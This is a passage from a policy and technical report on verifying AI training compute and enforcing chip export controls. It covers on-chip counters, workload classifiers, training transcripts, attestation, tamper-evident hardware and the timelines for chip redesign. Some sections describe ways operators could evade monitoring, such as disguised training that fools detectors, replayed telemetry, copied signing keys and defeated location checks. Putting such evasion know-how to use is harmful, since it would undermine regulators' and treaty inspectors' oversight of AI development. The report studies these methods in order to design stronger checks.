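Even a perfect count of a chip's operations could lead an auditor to the wrong legal conclusion. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The European Commission says developers needn't count this recomputation, but a count of the chip's operations would include it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. In the 8,000-chip example, repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter for each token. This would bring the chips' count to 1.28 × 10^25, and an honest developer would appear to be well over the threshold.

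The Commission also leaves out safety tests of the model and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. But it counts some work that may happen months earlier on different chips. If a developer uses an AI model to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The study for the Joint Research Centre would have excluded most such data because developers can reuse it for other models, although it acknowledged that the Act's preamble supports counting it.

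These definitions can greatly change how much computation is counted. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, according to the Joint Research Centre study. The study would count both, because the moves had little value for training any other model. A meter that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the total.

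### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs already supply readings that could replace the developer's guess about utilisation. One is the share of time that the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, are busy. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines this reading with the chip's clock speed to estimate utilisation for every job in a fleet, without changing the customers' programs. More detailed tools exist, but one adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to a program's running time.

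An auditor would need to know which number format the developer used at each stage, as well as how busy the tensor cores were, because 8-bit work produces twice as many operations per second as 16-bit work and the Commission counts all operations equally. The reading of tensor core activity also includes recomputation, and it reaches the auditor through software that the server's operator controls.

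A protected counter would deal with that last problem. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter in a secure part of the chip counts clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the chip signs the totals. To be useful, the counter should only go up and keep its total when the power goes off. As in a location check, each signed message should also include a fresh number so that the owner can't reuse an old message.

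No meter of this kind meets the standard a treaty would need. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and developing the separate guarantee processor for agreements between rival states.

### Adding up thousands of chips

Adding the totals from 8,000 chips is easy if everyone agrees that the chips all worked on one model, but the developer might not admit this. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer says that 80% of its data centre is answering users' questions and 20% is training, when the whole site is working on a single training run. A developer could also describe one long run as several unrelated short ones, each below the threshold.

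Petrie and colleagues propose that the chips exchange "receipts" to prevent this. Whenever a guarantee processor sends out an intermediate result, it attaches a signed record of the computation behind it. The next processor adds its own work and passes the record on. If a developer used the finished weights (the model's learned parameters) from one run to start another, the first run's computation total would come with them.

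The processors can't just add up the totals they receive, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results and the same work would be counted many times. Suppose eight chips each do one unit of work, share their results, and add together all eight totals. After ten rounds, each chip will record more than a billion units, although together they have done only 80. One solution is for each receipt to list the latest total for every chip that has contributed. A processor that receives several lists then keeps the highest figure for each chip instead of adding them. With 8,000 chips and eight bytes per figure, the list would take up 64 kilobytes, which is a lot to attach to every message. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that some processors could summarise the totals for whole groups.

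Receipts measure all the computation that could have contributed to a result, which can include computation the EU doesn't count. For example, if a new model learned from an older model's answers, its receipts might include all the computation used to train the older model, which the Commission excludes. An auditor could treat the receipts as an upper limit, but would still need the developer's records to work out the legal total.

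### Telling training from other work

Even an accurate total doesn't show whether a chip was training a model or answering users. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart with software that learns the typical pattern of each in readings such as power draw and memory use.

The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites is weaker evidence than it sounds. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a supercomputer with NVIDIA V100 GPUs, including the chip's activity, memory use, temperature and power draw. The jobs covered ten types of neural network, such as image recognisers and language models, in 26 variants. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised the best classification accuracy from 90% to just over 95% by summarising each job's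 readings over its whole length instead of taking a short sample.

However, all of those jobs were AI training, and the software only had to identify the neural network. It never had to tell AI from a climate simulation, or training from answering questions. The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, and the team seems to have divided the recordings by GPU rather than by job, so the software could have been trained on one GPU's recording and tested on a nearly identical one from the same job. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that real customers use more varied software and hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

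In April 2026 Ansari could still write that researchers had not systematically tested such software against deliberate evasion. Two studies have since done so.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs supply once a second without slowing the chip. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but it mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. At that rate, in a fleet of 100,000 chips answering users, about 3,000 would appear to be training at any moment.

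Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the detector to recognise them. They produced 20 families of disguise, and tested the detector on each family after training it on the other 19. It was right 92% of the time on average. When they spread the disguised training over several GPUs, it was right at least 99.6% of the time, probably because the chips also have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. The detector did worst against disguises that exploited knowledge of how it worked, catching between 43% and 87% of that training. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case.

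Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe outside the chip to measure the current flowing into a single H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. It caught at least 99% of training under three of four unfamiliar disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised the last figure to at least 98%.

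Disguises also slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. At those rates, the 40-day run would take 56 to 130 days, or the company would need many more chips to finish on time. A regulator might therefore accept a detector that misses some disguised training, because evading it requires so much extra time or hardware.

It is less clear how well a detector will work outside the laboratory that built it. Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors on new recordings from the same type of GPU. One classified every recording of a model processing prompts as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain part of this, but a regulator's equipment would differ too. Rahman and Tajdari's results are more encouraging. Their detector was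 more than 99% accurate on each of nine GPU models after learning only from the other eight. But that test used undisguised work, and their largest machines had eight GPUs.

A correct alarm still doesn't prove that anyone produced a model. Kimpson also ran a training program that threw away every update, so the model never learned anything. The monitor flagged all of that program's activity, just as it flagged real training.

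### Replaying a model's history

An auditor might want to trace a model's finished weights back to the data and computation that produced them. Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this called proof-of-learning, which Ansari summarises. The developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights during training and records which data the model saw between snapshots. A verifier later reruns the training between some of the snapshots to check the developer's record.

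Replay alone can't expose undeclared jobs. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for training transcripts addresses this by involving the chip:

1. From time to time, firmware on each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and computes a hash.
2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
3. Inspectors later choose some chips at random and read their logs.
4. The developer has to explain each hash with a transcript of a training run, including the snapshots, the data and the code.
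5. The verifier checks that a snapshot in the transcript produces the logged hash, then replays some of the segments.

A hash that no transcript accounts for suggests that the chip did undeclared work. The inspectors don't need to check many chips. If a hidden run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, however many chips the company owned. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the model, so the transcript also has to record how the developer divided the model among the chips.

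The amount of storage and computing needed depends on how often the developer saves a snapshot. If a snapshot of the 100-billion-parameter model takes roughly 12 bytes per parameter, to hold the weights and some running averages needed to resume training, it would be about 1.2 terabytes. The table compares two schedules for the 40-day run. In both, the verifier replays 60 segments, which gives a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 5% of all segments.

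| Snapshot taken | Storage | Chip-hours to replay 60 segments | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1.2 petabytes | 480,000 | 20 days |
| Every ten minutes | 6.9 petabytes | 80,000 | 3.3 days |

A company that can afford 8,000 H100s can afford either amount of storage. The verifier's share is harder to arrange, because somebody has to supply 1,000 trusted chips and the developer has to let its weights and data onto them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim mathematically without revealing the information behind it, could in principle avoid this. Shavit judged them too inefficient for large training runs and suggested a neutral cluster that both sides trust instead.

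Replays also rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round the result of each floating-point calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the machine adds first, because it rounds the 1 away, and to 1 if it subtracts first. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the chip model, the number of chips and the version of the software library. Each step of training starts from the results of the last one, so small differences can grow.

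Rounding errors can make replayed weights differ slightly from the originals, and changing even one bit of the weights changes the whole hash, so the hash of a replayed snapshot usually won't match the one in the chip's log. The verifier can use the logged hash only to confirm that the developer handed over the original snapshot. It then has to compare the original and replayed weights number by number, with some allowance for rounding. A generous allowance makes forgery easier, but a strict one would reject honest developers. Rounding errors have less time to build up over shorter segments, which is another reason to take snapshots often.

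Shavit left secure and efficient ways of checking transcripts to future work, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed the whole approach as needing research and development.

### Signed evidence from many chips

Almost all of this evidence passes through software that the operator could alter. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could fake the chip's built-in readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while running something else. Attestation could make that much harder.

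Rahman and Tajdari say that, in practice, their detector would need to read the chip's counters by a route that the server's software can't tamper with. The chip would have to sign the readings and tie them to a one-time number. There must also be proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program with a version that labels everything harmless. Their 98.2% figure assumes all of this protection. The H100 doesn't provide it, because its attestation report covers only firmware and settings, and its full protective mode turns the performance counters off.

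*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes measurements that don't depend on trusted firmware. They track timing and memory behaviour that correlates with real activity on the GPU. These measurements might show that a chip is busy, but they provide statistical clues, not a count of operations.

A large training run also needs attestation that covers many chips at once. Customers can now use NVIDIA's protective mode with groups of Hopper GPUs, and Vera Rubin's protected area covers a rack of 72 GPUs. Papers written before the latest hardware say that the mode works with only one GPU, and Ansari repeated this outdated claim in April 2026 from a 2025 source.

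The 8,000 chips in the example would fill 112 such racks. An auditor could check each rack's report, but would also have to establish that these racks worked together and that no others were involved. O'Gara and colleagues note that cluster-management software can already give a cooperative operator a detailed map of which chips are connected, but they doubt that regulators could rely on it if the operator were uncooperative. A single server or network card has information only about its own connections. The encrypted links proposed for approved groups could help, because the list of chips that received keys would be evidence of which chips took part. Proving the configuration of a whole cluster in this way is still a research problem.

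Attestation might also help auditors measure training compute as the law defines it, which differs from the arithmetic a chip performs. The training program, unlike the chip, tracks the model's parameter count, the number of tokens processed, and which calculations are repeats. If an auditor had examined the program beforehand, a protected environment could attest that this exact version ran and sign the total it reported. Ansari judges that this use of protected environments needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

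### Which questions a chip can answer

| Auditor's question | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip running approved firmware? | The chip can give a signed answer |
| Could this customer have reached 10^25 FLOP? | Billing records give a ceiling; no special chip is necessary |
| How hard did the chip work? | Counters can tell a cooperative operator; a signed total needs development |
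| Was it training a model? | Software is usually right about familiar work; disguised work needs more research |
| Which chips took part in the run? | Signed evidence can cover a rack; a whole cluster needs research |
| Did this run produce this model? | Needs research on transcripts and replay |
| Does the total include everything the law counts? | Not from the chip alone; the auditor needs the developer's records |
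| Is the model dangerous? | Not from the chip alone; someone has to test the model |

The EU uses training compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to the effect of changes made at the end of training. The Joint Research Centre study examined Tülu 405B, an open language model whose developers finished its training by showing it pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around one eighty-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 that went into the original model, so a meter would hardly register it. The overall test score rose only slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but the study warns that techniques using this little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for safety.

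The study also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, on the grounds that 10^25 would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower it. The Act allows officials to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but they need evidence about how the model behaves. A protected chip might one day prove that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular score, but people would still have to choose the test and decide what score is too high.

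## Do the checks hold when the chip's owner opposes them?

A signed reading from a chip is good evidence only if nobody has copied the signing key or altered the code that took the reading. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has largely aimed to protect users from other people, whereas a chip that reports on its user may have to resist that user. A company that rents GPUs for confidential work will report a fault in the protection because it wants the protection to work, but a smuggler who finds the same fault will keep quiet.

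People with physical access have defeated security features on commercial processors. How much this matters for a particular rule depends on what the owner would gain, how much they can spend and whether they mind getting caught.

### Types of opponent

CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

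Ansari sorts opponents by ability into companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Companies that want to avoid a licence or a reporting duty would mostly look for weaknesses in the software, and Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop them. A non-state group might tamper with selected chips. States have specialist laboratories, but even they would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

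Owners with the skill to defeat the checks can't always do so openly. A large cloud company has plenty of engineers but also a lot to lose. Petrie and Aarne expect it to involve only a few trusted employees in any cheating, since others might report it. But dozens of people at Volkswagen worked on the changes that let its cars falsely pass emissions tests. Petrie and Aarne think a state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and a state that had openly abandoned the treaty might use thousands.

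A smuggler may need to hide tampering at first but not later. While the chips are in Malaysia, the shell company has to look honest. Once the chips are in China and the company has disappeared, the smuggler has little reason to care whether an inspector could tell that someone had opened them.

### Making interference difficult

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to interfere with it, and tamper-resistant if interference costs too much for some attackers but not all. Most anti-tamper research has dealt with small, low-power devices such as smart cards, so engineers don't yet know how well these defences work on AI chips.

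The most obvious defence is a protective enclosure. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states could probably get through the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one fitted to a particular chip, but a single breach exposes every chip inside, and repairs are more awkward. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If the chips had been in sealed racks of 72 and half of the interruptions had required someone to open a rack, technicians would have opened each rack about once on average during that time. Designers could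 include spare chips to keep a rack working after a few failures, but the owner would have to pay for them.

Some commercial security devices already have sensors that erase their keys if someone tries to break in, as FlexHEG's enclosure would. The sensors need power even when the chip is off, so each enclosure would need a battery, and perhaps a power supply during shipping. Another option is to derive the key from physical irregularities in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure would then change the key, and no battery would be needed.

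Erasing a chip's keys protects a check, because the chip can no longer sign anything. But the chip can still calculate, so erasing the keys doesn't enforce a limit on an owner who doesn't mind getting caught. Some versions of FlexHEG would therefore also destroy the chip.

An enclosure puts all the protection in one place. Ansari points out that this makes the protection easier to strengthen but also creates a single point of failure. Petrie's proposal avoids that problem by spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for each block's own defences. The blocks could be bigger, since doubling the size of every one would still use only about 1% of an H100's transistors. The extra design work could be a bigger obstacle.

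If a key does leak, the chip maker can revoke that chip's certificate without affecting the others. But the maker has to know about the leak, and a person who has secretly copied a key has reason to hide it so that the key stays valid. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that investigators look into any chip that stops.

A flaw in the permanent circuits of a whole generation of chips would be much harder to deal with, because revoking all the keys would punish honest owners too. O'Gara and colleagues hope that regular replacement will limit the damage, assuming that AI chips last about three years and that designers fix known flaws in the next generation. But buyers who can't get new chips still want old ones. Chinese companies were still buying the H200 in 2026, four years after its generation reached the market.

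### Making interference visible

Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that the owner has interfered with it, though it doesn't prevent the interference. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for governance. Evading a check should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with it. A state may be able to afford the attack anyway, so the aim with states is to make sure the attack leaves evidence.

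The model for these checks is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals containers of nuclear material, a practice that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. A government could break a seal at any time, but it would have to explain the broken seal at the next inspection.

Inspectors don't have to open every enclosure. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes that they pick chips at random by identification number, at short notice, and that the data centre then give them access. If the owner has altered a share *a* of the chips, and an inspector recognises an altered chip with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

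1 − (1 − *a* × *d*)^*n*

Imperfect seals can be good enough. If an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips and inspectors recognise only half of the altered ones they examine, a sample of 600 would still expose the owner 95% of the time. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but they think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

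If the owner had altered only ten chips, the same inspection would find one of them 3% of the time. Random inspection therefore works well for enforcing rules about large training runs, which take thousands of chips, but poorly for protecting a secret that an attacker could steal from a single chip.

Inspections can also come too late to prevent a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about a month. If inspectors came every three months on average, they might find the broken seals only after the owner had finished training the model, though the prospect of discovery might have deterred the owner from starting.

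Seals don't protect against a flaw that was in the chip before it was sealed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors examine the design and then test a few randomly chosen finished chips against it. If every chip has the flaw, even a small sample will include it, but inspectors may not recognise it. O'Gara and colleagues note that more complex chips are harder for outsiders to attack, but that hidden changes in them are also harder for inspectors to spot.

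Ansari acknowledges other limits to the nuclear comparison. Chips, unlike nuclear material, don't give off radiation that border guards can detect. The IAEA works only where governments have agreed to let it in, and its system took decades to build. The need for consent matters most for export controls. A seal on a smuggled chip in China is useless to the United States because no American inspector will see it.

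### Useful leads or false assurance

Supporters of imperfect checks compare them with having no check at all. Petrie and Aarne say a system only has to be secure enough that most people wouldn't find it worth evading. Even a weak location check makes a smuggler either spend money to get around it or stop responding, which gives investigators a lead.

Critics worry about what officials will do when a chip passes. Ansari warns that policies which ignore determined opponents can create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they allow that existing features may turn out to be good enough. (The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the separate worry that the checks could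 endanger honest users.)

Both sides can be right about the same check. Suppose smugglers divert 5% of 100,000 exported chips, and a location check reveals 60% of the diversions. Officials learn about 3,000 chips they would otherwise have missed. But if the check makes officials confident enough to approve 300,000 chips, and the diversion and detection rates stay the same, smugglers divert 15,000 chips and 6,000 of them go unnoticed. That is more than the 5,000 diverted when officials approved only 100,000.

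Officials may well relax the rules in this way. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. That version would have the Commerce Secretary provide any recommendations for making export controls more flexible for chips with security mechanisms. The check might also deter smugglers and bring the 5% down, but nobody has measured by how much. Until someone does, it seems safer to use failed checks to start investigations than to use passes as a reason to approve more exports.

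### The strength each use needs

| Use | Main opponent | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Export leads | Smugglers, who stay hidden until the chips have gone | Keys that are expensive to copy chip by chip; follow-up when chips go silent; some visits to chips that pass |
| Domestic reporting | Companies with a lot to lose | Signed firmware, tamper evidence, random audits and penalties |
| Treaty verification | States cheating in secret | Tamper evidence, jointly examined designs, short-notice inspections and evidence from outside the chip |
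| Treaty enforcement | States breaking the rules openly | Chips that stop working before the owner can bypass the rule |

Checks used to generate export leads can meet a fairly low standard, provided that officials treat the results only as leads. The average cost of evasion per chip matters most, and it falls as smugglers spread the development cost over more chips. Suppose it cost $5 million to develop a way of copying keys and another $1,000 to use it on each chip. A smuggler with 100 chips would pay $51,000 per chip, more than the roughly $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues cite for an H100. A smuggler with 2,400 chips would pay about $3,100 per chip. A high development cost therefore deters small smugglers, but deterring large ones requires a high added cost for each chip.

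A smuggler loses almost nothing by letting a chip stop answering location checks, so well-protected keys add little if nobody investigates the chips that stop. Under Huizenga's text, the final rule "may" require companies to report failed checks, but it doesn't have to. The text also doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require location checks that need physical hardware changes, so the first checks would probably rely on whatever protection the chips already have.

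For domestic reporting, a regulator can send auditors, question employees and fine the company, so the chip doesn't have to withstand every attack. Ansari rates attestation from protected environments as a strong fit for domestic rules, but as usable for treaties only with caveats.

Treaty verification needs stronger protection because a state can put far more skill into cheating. Baker and colleagues say that secure boot must be at least tamper-evident, and that inspectors must make random checks for tampering unless the chip is fully tamper-proof. Treaty enforcement is the hardest case because evidence of tampering won't deter a government that has expelled the inspectors. No AI chip has been publicly shown to withstand attack by such a government.

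### Tests that would settle the matter

Hardware security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. In 2025 Baker and colleagues quoted NVIDIA as saying that it had no programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, about the price of three H100s. That is unlikely to tempt anyone who could sell the flaw to a large smuggling ring. CNAS recommended in 2024 that the US government pay outside experts to look for flaws, starting with a public prize for finding them in existing AI chips.

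A prize would show whether someone can defeat a check once. Officials also need to know what it costs to do so a thousand times, and whether inspectors would notice. Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of large-scale evasion within two years of the law taking effect. But the first checks would be due after one year, so officials could be relying on them well before they had the estimate.

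A blind trial could supply both numbers. Independent laboratories would alter some chips and mix them with untouched ones, and inspectors would try to tell them apart. If the inspectors identified all of 60 altered chips, the organisers could be 95% confident that inspectors would miss fewer than 5% of such alterations. The share of untouched chips wrongly flagged as altered would show how often inspectors accuse honest owners. The organisers could publish the costs and detection rates but give the methods only to the manufacturer.

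For treaties, each government would want its own laboratory to try to break the shared design. A successful attack would prove the design too weak, but a report that the attack had failed would be less conclusive, because a government that found a flaw might keep it secret to use later.

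## What has to be redesigned, at what cost and by when?

A rule that depends on a new chip feature can't take full effect until designers build the feature and enough of the new chips are in use. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could build well-protected governance features in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, the same study allowed four more years for those chips to become widespread. By these estimates, if work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

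To see what takes up that time, suppose the United States required every new AI chip to check for an operating licence and stop working if it doesn't have one.

### From the written rule to a finished layout

The Commerce Department would first have to write a requirement that engineers can test. A rule such as "The chip must not run without a licence" leaves out how long a licence lasts, what happens after a power cut, and how much an attacker should have to spend to defeat the check. Courts can settle an ambiguity in an ordinary rule years later, but a chip designer has to choose one interpretation and build it into the hardware. CNAS wanted the department to base the required features on the attackers it expects in each export market, and NIST to publish standards and sample designs.

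Security engineers then write a threat model, which describes who might attack the chip, how and at what stage. Two reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released on 25 August 2026 can help with this. They cover application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for a particular job. One report catalogues threats in 18 categories, including compromised design software and circuit blocks bought from other companies (IC News, *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*). The other recommends defences for the first of three "levels of assurance". According to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the right level depends on how much damage a failure would do to the country and how critical the chip is to the larger system. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) lists the factors for rating a threat, such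 as the access and resources an attack needs and how reliably an attacker could direct it.

The NSA wrote this guidance for military programmes, which need to guard against sabotage before a chip reaches them. A licensing chip must also resist tampering by its owner after delivery, and attacks by anyone who hijacks the licences to stop other people's chips. Petrie's threat model for embedded off-switches includes both dangers. Its main opponent is a secret project with perhaps $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it could spend up to $100,000 on each.

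The guidance also doesn't cover everything an AI chip needs. Rambus, which sells security designs for chips, notes that it mainly covers packages with one piece of silicon and leaves out firmware and software. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs combine two large pieces of silicon with stacks of memory. Rambus warns that securing each component doesn't make the whole package secure.

The chip designer designs the circuits but doesn't have to invent all the security circuits. Modern chips already contain many ready-made blocks from other companies, so Petrie considers adding security blocks standard procedure. Two roots of trust, Caliptra and OpenTitan, are open source. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block for data-centre processors. It protects the chip's identity, checks firmware at start-up and signs attestation reports. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced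 in 2019, can be a separate security chip or part of a larger one. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommended both for the guarantee processor because outsiders can audit them.

A licensing rule would require adding a meter to track use of the licence's allowance, storage for the regulator's public key, and a connection that can stop the main processor. The connection departs most from existing practice, because a root of trust normally lets the main processor run freely once the start-up checks have passed.

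Reusing an open design should save time, but OpenTitan itself took more than five years to get from its announcement to production of its first commercial chip, which began in early 2025, although that team had to build nearly everything from scratch. Serge Leef, a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, once said that a modern chip takes six to nine months to design and twice as long if it has to be secure, according to I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*. Leading AI chips take longer than nine months, so his estimate that security doubles the design time is probably more useful than the number of months he gave.

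Before manufacture, the designer's verification team simulates the chip to find mistakes. A flaw in the circuits is permanent, as SEMI's *Securing the chip design flow to tackle cyber threats* points out, and correcting it in later chips can mean months of delay and millions of dollars for new manufacturing masks. For the licence check, the team would have to show that no route through the chip avoids it and that it never stops a licensed chip. Because design software removes circuits that look redundant, the team would also have to make sure it doesn't remove the deliberately redundant backup counters that Petrie suggests for each security block. According to PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, the NSA tells designers in its catalogue to make sure nobody can strip or weaken a chip's physical protections during development.

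### From the factory to the scrapyard

The manufacturer or a testing company loads the keys that identify each chip. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Infineon, a German chipmaker, puts a key in its chips at the factory, and the buyer later obtains a certificate online to take over the root of trust and load its own keys. A licensing rule couldn't allow a complete takeover, because the owner could then replace the regulator's key. The designer would have to divide control so that the owner's keys protect the owner's data and the regulator's key affects only the licence. Petrie's hardwired public key can't be replaced, but somebody has to choose the regulator before the chip goes to the factory.

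Secure key loading can be expensive for cheap chips. For a location-tracking scheme, Infineon calculated in 2020 that doing the final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and decided against doing so. Even an extra $300 would add only 1% to the price of a $30,000 AI chip.

The designer's firmware team writes and signs the code that reads licences and stops the chip. Caliptra's firmware needs its vendor's signature and can also require the owner's, so a rule controlled by several governments would need more signers than the design provides for. The driver team adds licence delivery and a warning before licences expire, so that customers can save their work.

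Data-centre operators and the developers of cluster software have to plan jobs around the licences. A scheduler shouldn't start a ten-day job on chips whose licences expire in two days. A 40-day training run on 8,000 chips with weekly licences would need about 48,000 renewals. If one renewal in a million failed, the run would have about a 5% chance of at least one failure. That would matter little to an operator whose hardware already fails several times a day, but a fault that stopped all 8,000 chips at once would be much more serious.

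An independent laboratory would then certify the design. No established test covers a chip that has to enforce a rule on its owner. NIST is still consulting on the basics, and has held a workshop on how to measure, test and certify the security of semiconductor components. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) found that no single technique protects a chip well enough from design through manufacture. It suggests applying the strictest checks to the most critical chips and having neutral third parties carry them out.

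Certification can conflict with updates. A FIPS 140 certificate covers a specific version of a product, and getting one has often taken more than a year. If a licensing rule worked the same way, a chip maker with an urgent fix would have to ship uncertified firmware or leave a known flaw in place. CNAS's proposed security module would block any chip whose firmware was out of date, so the chip maker would have to support old chips for as long as people used them.

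When a chip is retired, its owner has to destroy the keys, and the chip maker has to revoke the certificate. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted leftover secrets from a discarded processor could in theory impersonate it. A smuggler could use a key extracted this way to answer location checks on behalf of a chip in China. OpenTitan has a permanent "scrap" state for discarded chips, but somebody has to put the chip into that state and record the change in the register.

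There seems to be no published estimate of the total cost, and Ansari leaves out economic costs. For example, if a company spent an extra $300 million on design, testing and certification and sold three million chips, that would add $100 per chip. A delay could easily cost more. NVIDIA would lose far more than $300 million in sales if a certification problem held up a new generation of chips for three months.

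### Three routes

| Route | Time until first use | Chips it reaches | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or software update | Months to about a year | Chips already sold, if their owners install it, and new ones | Relies on the protection already in the chip |
| Change to the next chip design | About 18 months to four years | Only chips made afterwards | Mistakes in the circuits are permanent |
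| New secure component | Probably several years for a strong version | New servers, and perhaps older ones if it replaces a network card | Little working hardware, and unknown effects on speed |

The quickest route suits export enforcement, while the slowest is aimed at international agreements. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the guarantee processor offers its most distinctive advantages for such agreements.

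A government can also use the routes one after another. CNAS suggested starting with a firmware licence on chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, then making chips tamper-evident, and working towards full tamper-proofing in later generations. Each stage would be useful before the next was ready, and the early stages would expose practical problems before chipmakers built the design into silicon.

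Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms support that order. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" have at least a working prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated as requiring research and development are plausible but lack prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to a working version. Some mechanisms appear twice because their simpler versions are closer to use.

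| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training when operators cooperate; rough power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised training; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; a chip register; attestation with commercial features; limits on cluster size from outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment and materials |
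| Requires research and development | Compute metering on the chip; attesting AI work in protected environments; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disabling; licensing enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' signatures; link limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

Nothing in the top row requires a change to the chip, and everything that clearly needs new silicon is in the bottom two rows. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work from April 2026, and chip companies may have made more progress in private. The ratings for recognising disguised training and for protected environments already look slightly dated.

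### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Four years for deployment sounds slow in an industry that is growing so fast. A simple calculation gives a rough check. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, and every new chip has the feature. If total computing power starts at 1, it reaches *g*^*t* after *t* years. The old chips still supply 1, so the new ones supply this share:

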